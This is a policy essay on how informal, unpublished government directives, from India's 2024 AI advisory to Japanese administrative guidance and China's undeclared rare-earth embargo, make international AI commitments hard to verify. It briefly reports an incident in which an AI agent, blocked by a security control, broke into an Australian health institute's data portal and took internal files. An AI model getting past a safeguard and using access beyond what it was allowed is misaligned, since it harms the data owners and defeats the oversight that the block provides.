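# Informal State Directives and the Verification of International AI Commitments

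## Informal directives and AI pledges

Governments steer companies through statutes and regulations, and also through phone calls, private meetings and unpublished letters. This informal steering matters for AI because states and firms have begun to make promises about how they will build, test and use AI systems, and other states want to be able to check whether those promises are kept. Someone who reads every law and company policy can still be wrong about what a laboratory is doing if the laboratory is following instructions given by phone.

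### India's advisory of March 2024

On 1 March 2024 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent social media companies and other online platforms a letter that it called an advisory. *India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) recounts that the ministry told platforms to seek its "explicit permission" before offering "under-tested and unreliable" AI models to Indian users. The ministry also demanded labels warning that a model might be wrong, a consent pop-up, and metadata to make AI-generated content traceable, according to the research group Internet Governance Project (2024). The law firm Fox Mandal adds that platforms had 15 days to report to the ministry on what they had done. The letter followed a row over Google's chatbot Gemini. A journalist had asked it whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies were "fascist", and the minister of state for IT, Rajeev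 Chandrasekhar, denounced its response.

The letter's legal force was uncertain from the start. It carried a warning of penalties, yet the government soon described it as an advisory, not a regulatory framework, and The Wire noted that its legal basis was unsettled. Start-ups protested that only giant corporations could afford the testing and approvals. On 4 March Chandrasekhar replied on X that the permission requirement applied to "significant platforms" and not to start-ups, Deccan Herald reported. In another post that day, described by Tech Policy Press, he reminded platforms that unlawful content could expose them to criminal liability and make them lose their safe harbour, the legal protection online intermediaries have for other people's content. He suggested that asking permission first would protect them.

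Within weeks the ministry replaced the letter. According to the news site Inc42, the new version dropped the requirements for prior approval and a status report, kept the labelling requirement, and still required platforms to comply immediately. Nachiappan sees the reversal as a sign of a nimble government, while Tech Policy Press saw an "ill-conceived and poorly drafted" document. A foreign official would have struggled to follow Indian AI policy that month, because the rules for launching a model tightened, narrowed and loosened without any change to a statute. Outsiders could at least trace these changes, because the text was public within days. If the ministry had telephoned the platforms instead, outsiders would have seen only that some models reached India late.

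### Definitions

An informal directive is an oral or unpublished instruction or request from a state body to firms that rests on no published legal act, regardless of the pressure behind it. Several countries have their own terms for versions of this practice. Administrative guidance (*gyosei shido* in Japanese) is non-binding official advice that firms follow because the same officials control permits, funds or favours. Window guidance is a central bank's unpublished instructions to banks on how much to lend and to whom, though in China the term is also used loosely for other regulators' verbal instructions. Jawboning is an American term for officials' use of informal pressure to get private parties to do what no formal order requires.

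A secret formal order differs from an informal directive, although the public may know equally little about both. Officials issue the order under a published law, and that law or the order itself forbids disclosing the order's content or even its existence. Outsiders can still learn from the statute who may issue such orders, to whom and for what purpose. With an informal directive, they have no such starting point. Published soft law, such as a voluntary code or a set of official guidelines, isn't binding either, but anyone can read it and compare it with what firms do. India's advisory doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. When the ministry sent it out, it looked much like a written informal directive. Three days later, when a minister was explaining it on X, it was closer to soft law that the government had published badly.

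An AI commitment is a promise, binding or not, by a state or a firm about how AI is developed, tested, released or used. Verification is how one party gains confidence that another is keeping an agreement.

### Why firms comply and why officials prefer to ask

A firm can refuse a request that has no legal force, but refusing is usually risky. The officials who ask may also decide whether the firm gets an operating permit, a government contract or a research grant, and they do not have to mention this power. The firm will need the same officials again next year, and it may fear an investigation or a new regulation that it would like even less than the request. In India, the pressure came from the risk of liability. Chandrasekhar called the permission process an "insurance policy" for platforms that consumers could otherwise sue, a point that officials usually leave unsaid. A platform that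 ignored the letter might have broken no clear rule, but it would have had no ministry approval to cite if it were later prosecuted or sued.

Some firms comply with an informal directive out of fear, but others agree with the request or are glad of an excuse to do what they already wanted to do. Outsiders find it hard to tell these motives apart because willing and frightened firms behave alike.

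Officials can issue informal directives quickly. A regulation may need consultation, drafting and a vote, whereas a ministry can send a letter in an afternoon and change its scope with a social media post. Officials can also deny a directive or at least play it down, as the Indian government did when it called its letter only an advisory. Secrecy can also have a legitimate purpose, because publishing an order to stop a line of research, such as the pause in cryptography research that US officials requested from AI laboratories in 2026, could point attackers to the weakness that worried the government.

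### How an unwritten instruction defeats a pledge

Suppose one state promises a rival that its own laboratories will not release any powerful model without outside testing. The rival reads the laws, the licences and the companies' published policies, and finds them all consistent with the promise.

Officials could still tell a laboratory to do what the pledge forbids. For example, they might ask it to give an untested model to a favoured customer while leaving its public policy unchanged. The rival's documents would still accurately record the official policy, but they would no longer describe what happens in practice.

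Officials could also quietly end a practice that the pledge relied on. For example, laboratories might give outside testers early access out of habit, though no rule requires it. If a ministry official suggests that they stop, the testing shrinks and the laboratories can cite cost or staffing. Nobody has clearly broken a written term, and the rival may not notice unless it kept a record of the earlier practice.

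An informal directive can also impose real restraint that rivals do not credit because they cannot see it. A government might tell its laboratories to hold back a dangerous capability and say nothing in public. The rival finds no law or announcement, assumes that work continues, and races against a competitor that has slowed down. Verification has failed even though no one has cheated, because its purpose is to reassure each side when the other complies. Unlike in the other two situations, the state that gave the directive may want to prove that it exists, but it is hard to do so without revealing what the directive was meant to protect.

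The opposite error is a false alarm, in which an observer infers a directive when firms acted for their own reasons. Chinese purchases of American chips show how easily this could happen. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that there had been "a paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced AI chip that Chinese buyers could get under licence. He connected this with China's effort to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Weak orders would be consistent with unpublished Chinese guidance on buying AI chips, but also with buyers' worry about the next change in US export rules, which Washington had tightened that same week.

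In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, officials issue a directive in 10, and firms always obey. In the other 90, firms make the same move anyway one time in five. An observer will see the move 28 times, 10 times because of a directive and 18 times without one. If the observer alleges a directive each time, they will catch every real one, but only about 36% of the accusations will be right. A state that acts on such accusations may retaliate against a rival that was keeping its word.

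### What there is to check

How far a hidden instruction can undermine a pledge depends on what the pledge covers. Some pledges concern a physical quantity. A limit on compute, the processing power used to train or run AI models (often counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP), is in practice a limit on chips, buildings and electricity. A secret order cannot remove a data centre, and a rival may be able to observe it by national technical means, a state's own ways of monitoring another without its consent, such as satellites. However, a count of chips inside China would miss the computing power that Chinese entities can rent from data centres overseas, which the US chip restrictions of November 2026 extended to cover.

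Other pledges concern a product's behaviour. Any user could have checked whether a chatbot in India carried the warning label that the ministry wanted. Such tests are cheap and easy to repeat. Repeating them can reveal that a model has changed, but seldom who asked for the change, and outsiders cannot run them on models that a company keeps in-house.

A firm's internal conduct is harder to verify. Evidence of whether a platform applied for permission before a launch, or whether a laboratory ran the safety tests it describes, is mainly in the firm's own records and its staff's memories. A verifier needs access to both, and the officials who gave an informal directive may be able to discourage that access.

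A government's intentions are the hardest to verify. If a government promises to warn a rival of an accident, for example, the rival has almost nothing to inspect until an accident happens and it can see whether the warning comes.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which a group of leading AI companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, are mostly about internal conduct. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks, set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but it is much harder to know whether the company measured the risks honestly, or whether it stopped when it could not keep them below its threshold. The commitments also let companies withhold details whose publication would increase risk. That exception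 is sensible, but it would make it easier for a company to conceal a quiet request from its government. Only the companies made these commitments, so no government promised in them not to make such requests.

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The steps that China and the United States took in 2026 depend more on what the two governments intend. CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点* (2026) sets out the short history of these steps. After a summit in San Francisco in 2023, the two countries agreed to hold government talks on AI, and they met once, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, their presidents affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to hold government talks on AI.

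In September, before Xi's state visit to Washington, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). China's commerce ministry said that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in New York (CCTV News, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). At the White House on 24 September, Xi spoke of preventing the misuse of AI and keeping it under human control, and Trump said that the two countries should keep talking about it (Xinhua, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈*, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House published its account late that night, Washington time, and the Chinese statement came out on the 26th.

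The American version is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to the text quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, would hold the next exchange by November 2026, and would have a bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the same substance, with the next round "in November". The Chinese foreign ministry's statement ran to one page, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) called it "light on details".

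The two accounts differ most plainly on what to call the technology. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua wrote "artificial intelligence" and mentioned no agreement about terminology. Its account of the leaders' next meeting, in November, uses "super intelligence" only when paraphrasing Trump, while Xi still speaks of artificial intelligence. The choice of term matters little, but the two records disagree on the only item in the package that anyone can check by reading.

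The two statements agree on the incident channel, partly because both give so little detail about it. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would owe the other. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent that was collecting medical data met a security block, got into the data portal of an Australian government health institute and took internal files. OpenAI apologised publicly in late September. Neither statement settles whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about an event like that, which happened in a third country and did no obvious harm to China.

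Chinese commentary recognised the gap. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited people involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, who said that time had been short and that the two countries planned to discuss specifics in November. It argued that an oral understanding would not be enough, and proposed common definitions of serious risk and rules on which incidents to report, how fast, and what should happen if a side failed to report. The American side set a limit on such rules. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

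Even with good definitions, the channel would depend on a laboratory's internal conduct and a government's intentions, neither of which outsiders can easily see. The laboratory has to tell its government about an incident, and the government has to choose to pass the report on. If an official privately advised the laboratory to keep the incident quiet, the process would fail at the first step. The government could later say that it had not known, and for its senior leaders this may be true.

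Outsiders could not tell whether the US-China channel on AI existed. Kevin Rudd, global president of the US think tank Asia Society and a former Australian prime minister, told CCTV in early October that he understood the channel was already running. Five weeks later, US Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two countries were still setting it up, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026).

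It is also unclear whether the November round took place. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* records that on 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry for the date and the level of the officials who would attend, and the spokeswoman referred him to "the competent department". Sputnik reported in a headline of 11 November that the two countries were launching a new round, but the remark it attributes to Bessent is closer to saying that they had begun work on one. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still listed the talks as upcoming, as did Caixin's opinion piece *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) a week later. By 5 December no readout, list of participants or agreed text had surfaced. This is some evidence that the round was delayed, though the public record would look the same if both governments had kept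 the meeting quiet.

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent described another AI pledge. He said that, under an understanding between the two leaders, people should "always be involved" when AI makes military decisions, and no major military operation should start without a human taking part. Xinhua's Chinese readout, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), contains a more general line from Xi about guarding against AI safety risks and keeping AI under human control, but nothing about military decisions or a dialogue round. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

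"Involved" could cover a great deal. CCTV, citing CNN, reported that US forces prepared to board a merchant ship after an analyst's chatbot wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear material. Just before the operation began, an officer rechecked the report and found that AI had helped to write it. Humans were involved at every stage, including those that went wrong. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) also lists the two presidents' next planned meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

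## Japan: guidance to industry and banks

For decades, Japanese officials steered much of the country's industry and banking through requests. An unusual amount of evidence about those requests later came out in trade disputes and economic studies. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which oversaw manufacturing and foreign trade, was the agency best known for this practice.

### How MITI secured compliance

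In 1998, a WTO dispute panel linked compliance with Japan's administrative guidance to the state's wide involvement in the economy. MITI's dealings with chip makers in 1986 and 1987 illustrate this. The fullest record of them is *Japan – Trade in Semi-conductors* (1988), a dispute panel report under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that governed world trade before the WTO. MITI's minister and one of its bureau chiefs called producers and exporters to meetings and asked them not to sell chips abroad below cost. They pointed out the likely consequences of ignoring the request, and repeated it when firms did not comply. Manufacturers and exporters had to report their costs and export prices to the ministry, which also issued the export licences they needed. Japan told the panel that MITI had never refused a licence because a price was too low. But Irwin (1996), in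 *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict*, notes that delays in approving licences could "unexpectedly" arise for firms that resisted.

Firms also had reasons to comply with MITI's requests. Japan told the panel that MITI's monitoring helped "stamp out suspicion among companies that others were cheating". A firm that wants to charge more but fears that its rivals will undercut it may welcome a ministry that monitors every firm. The production cuts that MITI requested were also profitable. Irwin cites reports that Japanese producers made $1.2 billion in 1988 on a single type of memory chip.

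Even so, guidance did not always work. MITI had no statutory power to make chip makers cut output, and according to Irwin it had difficulty persuading them. The industry's trade association felt that the ministry had abandoned it in negotiations with Washington, which may explain some of the reluctance. American officials had not thought much about how MITI would carry out what Japan had agreed to. When firms were slow to comply, it looked to them as though Japan was stalling.

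### The 1986 arrangement and its side letter

The negotiations followed a collapse in chip prices in 1985. American firms filed complaints of dumping, which means selling abroad at unfairly low prices. The US Semiconductor Industry Association also petitioned Washington under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the United States to retaliate against unfair foreign trade practices. According to Irwin, the association's evidence of a closed Japanese market was circumstantial. American producers had over 83% of sales in the United States and 55% in Europe, but only 11% in Japan. The association could not point to any current Japanese rule that explained the gap, and Irwin observes that the figures also fit a simpler explanation, that each country's producers dominated their home market.

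The two governments concluded a five-year arrangement on 2 September 1986. Japan agreed to monitor the costs and export prices of its chips to prevent dumping in the United States and other countries. It would also "impress upon" Japanese chip users the need to take advantage of better access for foreign suppliers, while Washington would "impress upon" American producers the need to pursue sales in Japan. The arrangement itself therefore called for informal directives, since each government promised to talk to its companies rather than to pass a law. President Reagan (1986) had already suspended the Section 301 case in a memorandum of 31 July, but only as long as the commitments were fulfilled.

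In the confidential *The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter* (1986), Japan recognised the American industry's expectation that foreign-affiliated companies would win "at least slightly above 20 percent" of the Japanese market within five years. Japan considered that this "can be realized" and welcomed the prospect, but added that the result would depend on competition, on the efforts of sellers and buyers, and on both governments. Read strictly, the letter committed Japan only to encourage purchases and to support foreign firms' sales. The American industry association, however, told Reagan that the US share "must show a steady increase" to that level by 1991.

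The secret number became public within days of the deal's announcement, when the Los Angeles Times' *Pact With Japan* reported an "understanding" that foreign producers should have 20% of the market. Outsiders could therefore learn the figure without knowing what Japan had promised to do about it.

MITI encouraged purchases in its usual way. A bureau chief wrote to major chip users in September 1986 and July 1987, the minister met the ten largest in March and May 1987, and the ministry regularly surveyed firms' purchases. Progress was hard to judge because the two sides disagreed on what to count. During negotiations over a successor agreement, the trade publication Tech Monitor reported that the foreign share was 19% by Japan's measure and 13% by Washington's, because only Japan counted transfers within companies, such as IBM's shipments to IBM Japan. The disagreement was more basic in 1988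 talks between the two countries' industry associations, where the Japanese side rejected market share as the right measure of access, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microchip Talks Generate Heat but Little Else*.

The 1991 successor agreement kept the 20% figure but said it was not a guarantee, a ceiling or a floor, and moved the deadline to the end of 1992. Foreign firms' share reached 20.2% in the last quarter of that year. Irwin thinks MITI's pressure on buyers and a larger American presence in Japan probably explain the rise. The share alone cannot show how much each contributed.

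### Monitoring export prices

MITI already licensed chip exports to enforce COCOM controls, which kept sensitive technology from communist countries. From November 1986 it also used the licensing system to monitor prices. In January 1987 it lowered the value above which a shipment needed a licence from ¥1 million to ¥50,000, because some exporters had been splitting contracts to avoid the requirement. Applications almost doubled, and processing took from a couple of weeks to several months.

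Exporters who failed to report prices or reported false ones faced up to six months in prison or a fine of up to ¥200,000. Charging a low price carried no penalty. When MITI found a price "extremely below cost", it told the firm so and expressed its concern, but this was a request with no legal force.

The ministry also guided production volume. Every quarter it compiled a forecast of supply and demand and expected each manufacturer to keep production roughly in line with it. In February 1987 it guided companies to cut first-quarter output to 23% below the level of late 1986, and later asked for a second-quarter cut of 32% from the same base.

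These figures come from a position paper that Japan gave the United States in the second week of April 1987 to argue that it was complying with the agreement. The United States retaliated anyway, imposing 100% tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese imports on 17 April. Irwin mentions reports that MITI was secretly pleased, because the tariffs showed Japanese firms why they should follow its directives.

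### The European complaint and the panel's test

Customers elsewhere suspected that they were paying for the settlement. The European Economic Community (EEC) complained that Japan was restricting exports in breach of Article XI:1 of GATT, which prohibits export restrictions other than duties, taxes and charges. It argued that MITI's guidance was binding "in a practical sense". It added that if non-binding measures could never break the rule, the treaty would favour countries whose governments preferred to use them.

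Japan replied that monitoring was "mere watching" and that firms had raised prices in their own interest. It told the panel that Japanese society was "not so feudalistic" that companies readily accepted every non-binding request. It also suggested that some manufacturers found it convenient to blame MITI when, for commercial reasons, they failed to deliver chips to foreign customers. A company that says it is acting on government orders may be telling the truth, or it may be protecting its relationship with a customer.

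The GATT panel began with the wording of the article, which refers to "measures" and not to laws or regulations. It accepted that some non-mandatory requests would fall outside the article, since governments talk to companies in many ways. To decide whether MITI's guidance fell inside it, the panel set a test with two parts:

1. There had to be reasonable grounds to believe that "sufficient incentives or disincentives existed" for the non-mandatory measures to take effect.
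2. The operation of the measures had to be "essentially dependent on Government action or intervention".

The panel reasoned that if both conditions were met, guidance differed from a mandatory requirement only in form. It concluded from the following evidence that both were met.

| Evidence | What the panel inferred |
|---|---|
| The 1986 arrangement, and Japan's assurance to Washington in April 1987 that it had taken action to stop sales below cost | Firms knew that cheap exports would prevent their government from keeping a promise, with bad consequences for Japan |
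| Compulsory reports on costs and export prices | MITI could identify any firm that sold below cost, and the firms knew it |
| MITI's repeated requests | The ministry was prepared to go on asking until the sales stopped |
| The quarterly supply and demand forecasts | The government had helped to bring production down, which reinforced its other measures |
| Firms' behaviour between September 1986 and January 1987, when they were under less constraint | Firms were inclined to produce and sell more than MITI wanted |
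| The position paper, which mentioned "recently-ordered production cut-backs" | By Japan's own description, the government had brought about the cuts |
| Japan's statement that the system "would collapse" if firms ignored MITI and pursued their own profits | Preventing sales below cost depended on the government's involvement |

The fifth item comes close to a natural experiment. The panel could compare what firms did under light pressure with what they did a few months later under heavier pressure, which made it harder to argue that the firms had simply changed their minds. The position paper damaged Japan's case even more. Japan had described its guidance as effective when it wanted to satisfy the United States, and then had to argue in Geneva that the same guidance was only monitoring.

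The price data gave the European case much less support. The panel noted that demand, exchange rates, product cycles and anti-dumping investigations all affected chip prices, and that the figures gave no clear picture. It found only "some evidence" that export prices had risen after the measures began. An observer with only the price data, and no documents or record of how the system worked, would have had a weak case.

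The panel ruled that the measures as a whole broke Article XI:1. It also treated delays of up to three months in issuing export licences as a separate unlawful restriction, although MITI had changed its procedures in November 1987 to avoid them. GATT's council adopted the report on 4 May 1988 (Raghavan 1988, *Semi-Conductor Panel Report Adopted, But*). In March 1989, Japan announced that it would collect price information only after chips had been exported (Raghavan 1989, *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring*).

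The EEC lost the other half of its case, which concerned access to the Japanese market. It alleged that MITI was quietly telling companies to buy American chips, and it cited the US industry association's account of the 20% expectation. Japan answered that it had never promised any country a specific share, and the United States told the panel that there was "no secret understanding on preferential access for US companies". The panel found no sign of preference for American products in MITI's guidance to chip users. Import statistics showed that sales from other foreign suppliers had grown faster than those from American ones. The panel called it conjecture that Japanese buyers would assume they were supposed to favour American chips.

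The panel's reasoning on this point does not mention the side letter. The letter would have helped the EEC show that a figure existed, but the EEC might still not have won the argument, because the letter referred to foreign-affiliated companies in general and not to American ones. Both governments' denials were compatible with the letter's wording, which shows that a state can ask another about a secret promise, receive an accurate answer, and still not learn what it wanted to know.

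### Japan–Film: a measure without proof of effect

A decade later the United States brought its own case about Japanese guidance, and lost. It argued before the WTO panel that Japan had spent 30 years keeping foreign photographic film, especially Kodak's, out of normal distribution channels. Most main wholesalers in Japan carried only one brand of film. The United States blamed a series of cabinet decisions, reports, guidelines and rules on shops and promotions, dating back to 1967.

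Much of the case was a non-violation complaint, an unusual type of claim that can succeed even if the measures at issue broke no trade rule. The United States bore the burden of proving, with a detailed justification, that Japan had applied a measure, that the United States had legitimately expected a benefit from Japan's tariff cuts, and that the measure had upset the competitive position those cuts had created for imported film.

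The panel held that a government action could count as a measure without meeting the 1988 test, and that even non-binding exhortations might count where business and government worked closely together. It found that MITI's 1970 guidelines on terms of trade for film qualified, for example. The ministry had published them with a statement that it intended "to see to it" that terms improved, and had asked industry associations to put them into practice and report back by November 1970. The panel's broad reading of "measure" was an early step towards the WTO's later rules on unwritten measures.

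The claim failed on causation. The United States said the guidelines had tied wholesalers to Japanese manufacturers, but the panel read them as discouraging rebates, not imposing uniform terms. They also made no distinction between domestic and foreign film. The timing was stronger evidence against the claim, because Konica's wholesalers all dealt in a single brand by 1955, and three of Fuji's four main wholesalers did so by 1968, before MITI issued the guidelines. The fourth followed in 1975, apparently because Kodak refused to deal with it directly. Single-brand wholesaling was also normal in other large markets, including the United States, where nobody attributed it to government guidance.

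The United States also argued that the measures worked in combination. Japan replied that "nothing combined with nothing is still nothing". The panel accepted that a combined effect was possible in principle but wanted specific evidence of how the measures interacted.

The United States also made a claim about rulings that Japan had never published. It alleged that officials enforced the law on gifts and other sales promotions mainly through informal warnings, and that some of these changed the rules for later cases. The panel agreed that the vast majority of enforcement actions were unpublished, and asked how the United States could be expected to know what an unpublished ruling contained. Japanese authorities and trade bodies had refused almost all American requests for information. The panel still wanted at least one example of a policy that had changed in this way, and the United States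 had none.

Kodak's experience with postcards shows how hard such examples are to verify. According to an affidavit in the case, Kodak had agreed with the Ministry of Posts in 1987 to sell photographic postcards in post offices. The ministry then withdrew, allegedly under pressure from a retailers' association, and advised Kodak to drop the plan. Kodak complied because it saw commercial risks in refusing. Japan responded that nobody in the relevant office remembered the incident. The panel did not need to decide who was right, since the episode had no clear link to the measure at issue, but with no document on either side it would have had little evidence to consider.

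The two cases suggest that a complainant must show that guidance had an effect, as well as that it existed. In the chip dispute, the complainant could point to a recent change in behaviour, a plausible account of the pressure and the government's own description of what it had done. In the film dispute, the guidance was often easy to find, since MITI had published some of it in its gazette, but the market had looked much the same before the guidance was issued.

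### The Bank of Japan's lending guidance

Economists had better data on the Bank of Japan. From 1961 to 1991 the central bank gave window guidance (*madoguchi shido*) to selected commercial banks, which had no legal duty to comply. *Japanese Corporate Investment and Bank of Japan Guidance of Commercial Bank Lending* (Hoshi, Scharfstein and Singleton, 1993) describes how banks reported their lending and borrowing positions to the central bank, which then advised them on how much to increase their loans or on the total they should hold. The central bank sometimes also steered money towards or away from particular sectors, as in 1973, when it restrained loans to trading companies.

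Whether window guidance worked was disputed even while it was in use. Horiuchi (1977), in *Effectiveness of "Lending Window Operations" as a Restrictive Monetary Policy Measure*, reported that most observers thought it highly effective, but argued that limits on only some lenders would achieve nothing. Suppose the central bank restrains the big "city banks" but not regional banks. The city banks lend less, so they need to borrow less from other banks, and the interest rate on loans between banks falls. Regional banks, which had been lending their spare money to the city banks, now find it more profitable to lend to companies. In Horiuchi's model, this continues until their extra loans fully replace the ones the city banks did not make.

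Other economists found gaps in the argument, as Hoshi and colleagues recount, so the question had to be settled with data. Eguchi pointed out that banks may hold more idle reserves when the interbank rate falls, so regional banks do not replace all the lost loans. Teranishi, and separately Shinohara and Fukuda, noted that the Bank of Japan tended to lend less to private banks when the interbank rate fell, which would also leave less money for companies.

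Rhodes and Yoshino (1999), in *Window Guidance by the Bank of Japan*, used the actual guidance given to city banks to test whether the banks complied and whether other lenders made up the difference. They found high compliance in the first two decades and signs of weakening in the final years. They rejected the idea that other lenders had simply displaced the guided banks, especially in the early period, when the government regulated financial markets tightly.

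Hoshi and colleagues studied how guidance affected companies. They lacked a long series of guidance figures, so they used an indirect measure, the share of lending to companies that came from institutions subject to guidance. This share fell substantially in the two periods of strict guidance. They analyzed it together with the interbank interest rate and the growth of companies' capital and inventories, using a vector autoregression, a statistical model in which each variable depends on the past values of all the variables. They concluded that monetary policy in general, and window guidance in particular, had an important effect on investment in both capital and inventories. The conclusion about window guidance is less secure because the measure is indirect. As they acknowledge, the central bank's other operations could also change the mix of lenders.

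They then compared manufacturers during the tight period of 1979 and 1980. Some belonged to a *keiretsu*, a group of companies with close ties to particular banks and insurers, and others were independent. All else equal, the *keiretsu* firms invested more than the independents when guidance was strict, but not when it was lax. Independent firms also tended to cut investment when they were short of cash, especially in 1979 and 1980. One would expect this pattern if banks that had to ration loans lent to their usual customers first. Insurance companies, which were not subject to guidance, increased their lending fastest in the same period, so some displacement did occur, though it did not cancel the effect.

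According to the same study, banks lent as much as their guidance allowed or more in 1979 and early 1980, because the limits were tight. Lending again matched guidance between 1985 and 1988, but by then the central bank was accepting the banks' own plans. An observer who saw only that lending matched guidance could not have told whether the central bank was directing the banks or accepting their plans.

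These tests were possible because window guidance left a numerical record. Hoshi and colleagues could plot quarterly guidance to city banks from 1978 to 1988 against the banks' actual lending. They also had lending figures for insurers and other institutions outside the system, a market interest rate for loans between banks, and data on individual manufacturers. A spoken request to a single company to delay a product would leave no comparable series, and there might be no similar company that had not received the request to use as a comparison.

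Window guidance also has a counterpart in China. Angrick and Yoshino (2018), in *From window guidance to interbank rates*, compared the two countries' monetary policy historically and quantitatively. They describe Japanese policy up to the 1990s as a mix of interest-rate tools and quantity tools, such as lending targets, and see similarities in the present Chinese system. The comparison makes it reasonable to look for similar effects in China, but it cannot establish that a particular Chinese bank received a particular instruction. To establish that, an outsider would need the lending targets themselves, which Rhodes and Yoshino had for Japan.

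### The right to ask for guidance in writing

Japan later tried to make guidance easier to trace. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 gave people and companies that received administrative guidance the right to ask for it in writing. Such a document could help a verifier by settling a dispute like the one over Kodak's postcards. But the recipient has to ask for it, and a company has no reason to do so if it is happy with the request, and may not want to if it is trying to stay on good terms with the ministry.

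The WTO film case offers some evidence on whether formal reform changed officials' habits, although it concerns a different reform. Under Japan's Large Stores Law, officials had required anyone planning a big shop to explain the plan to local retailers before filing it with the government. MITI formally abolished this requirement in January 1992. In 1995 Japan's Management and Coordination Agency surveyed six of MITI's regional offices and six prefectural or local governments. The United States read the results as showing that nine of the twelve still regularly required or urged companies to consult local shops first. Japan said that this happened only in exceptional cases and that it had corrected them. The WTO panel accepted that there was anecdotal evidence of continued guidance, but not that the guidance amounted to a general rule. This evidence existed only because one part of the Japanese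 government had checked on another.

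## China's undeclared trade embargoes

The European complaint in the semiconductor dispute of the 1980s relied largely on Japan's own account of its guidance. Governments that suspect China of cutting off trade have seldom had such an account from Beijing. In three cases between 2010 and 2021, Beijing denied a restriction or did not announce one, and outsiders relied mainly on companies' reports and trade statistics. A state that sees a rival's chip purchases or model releases suddenly stop would be in much the same position.

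### Rare earths to Japan, 2010

Rare earths are 17 metals used in products such as hybrid cars, phones and missile guidance systems. China provided more than 90% of the world's supply in 2010. On 7 September that year, a Chinese trawler rammed Japanese coastguard ships near the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims and calls the Diaoyu. Japan detained the captain, and China demanded his release.

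Traders soon reported that shipments of rare earths to Japan had stopped on 21 September. According to *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*, by Wang, Cook and Teixeira, the New York Times and Nikkei broke the story two days later. On 24 September the newspaper Asahi quoted an executive at a rare-earth manufacturer in China, who said customs officials had told the firm to "stop exports until the 29th". This is the most specific account of an instruction in the case because it includes who issued the instruction and when it would end, but it comes from one executive.

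A spokesman for China's commerce ministry said that China had "not issued any measures" intended to restrict rare-earth exports to Japan, according to Taiwan Thinktank's *China denies rare earth ban on Japan* (2010), which also reports that major traders in both countries had not heard of a ban. His statement could be literally true even if customs officers had stopped cargoes on a spoken instruction. In October, Premier Wen Jiabao told a business summit that China had to manage its rare-earth industry, "but there won't be any embargo" (Jamestown Foundation, 2010).

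The commerce minister, Chen Deming, suggested on television that exporters might have stopped selling because of their own feelings towards Japan. Global Trade Alert, a project that tracks trade policy, notes that ten of the 32 companies licensed to export rare earths were foreign, and so unlikely to have acted out of Chinese patriotism.

A survey by Japan's economy ministry also counts against the minister's explanation. *Politics, markets, and rare commodities* (Vekasi, 2018) reports that the ministry asked 152 firms and 66 replied. All 31 that traded in rare earths reported trouble importing them. A quarter described new licensing procedures that they could not fulfil, 35% said Chinese customs had denied licences, and 45% said goods had been stopped in the customs area. Exporters who refused to sell to Japan would have had no reason to send goods to customs. However, more than half of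 the firms did not reply, and Vekasi points out that Japanese businesses and officials had an incentive to exaggerate.

Japan released the captain within days, but traders reported delays until mid-November. Physics Today's *Trade officials consider how to react to China's rare-earth policy* (2010) relays a New York Times report that Japan found it hard to respond through the WTO because China had neither acknowledged nor documented the embargo.

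### Comparing targeted and untargeted flows

A fall in trade after a political quarrel is weak evidence of an undeclared embargo on its own, since demand, prices and shipping also change. Analysts can get stronger evidence with a method called difference-in-differences. They compare the trade flow they suspect a government of restricting with a similar flow it had no reason to restrict, measuring both before and after the date of the suspected order. They then use the change in the untargeted flow to estimate how the other would have changed without an order.

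The figures below are invented. They show one exporting country's monthly sales of a metal to two customers.

| Invented example | Average over three months before | Average over three months after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (suspected target) | 1,000 tonnes | 400 tonnes | −60% |
| Country B (not targeted) | 2,000 tonnes | 1,600 tonnes | −20% |

If sales to A had fallen by 20%, as sales to B did, A would have received 800 tonnes a month. It received 400, so the estimated effect of the order is a loss of half the expected trade:

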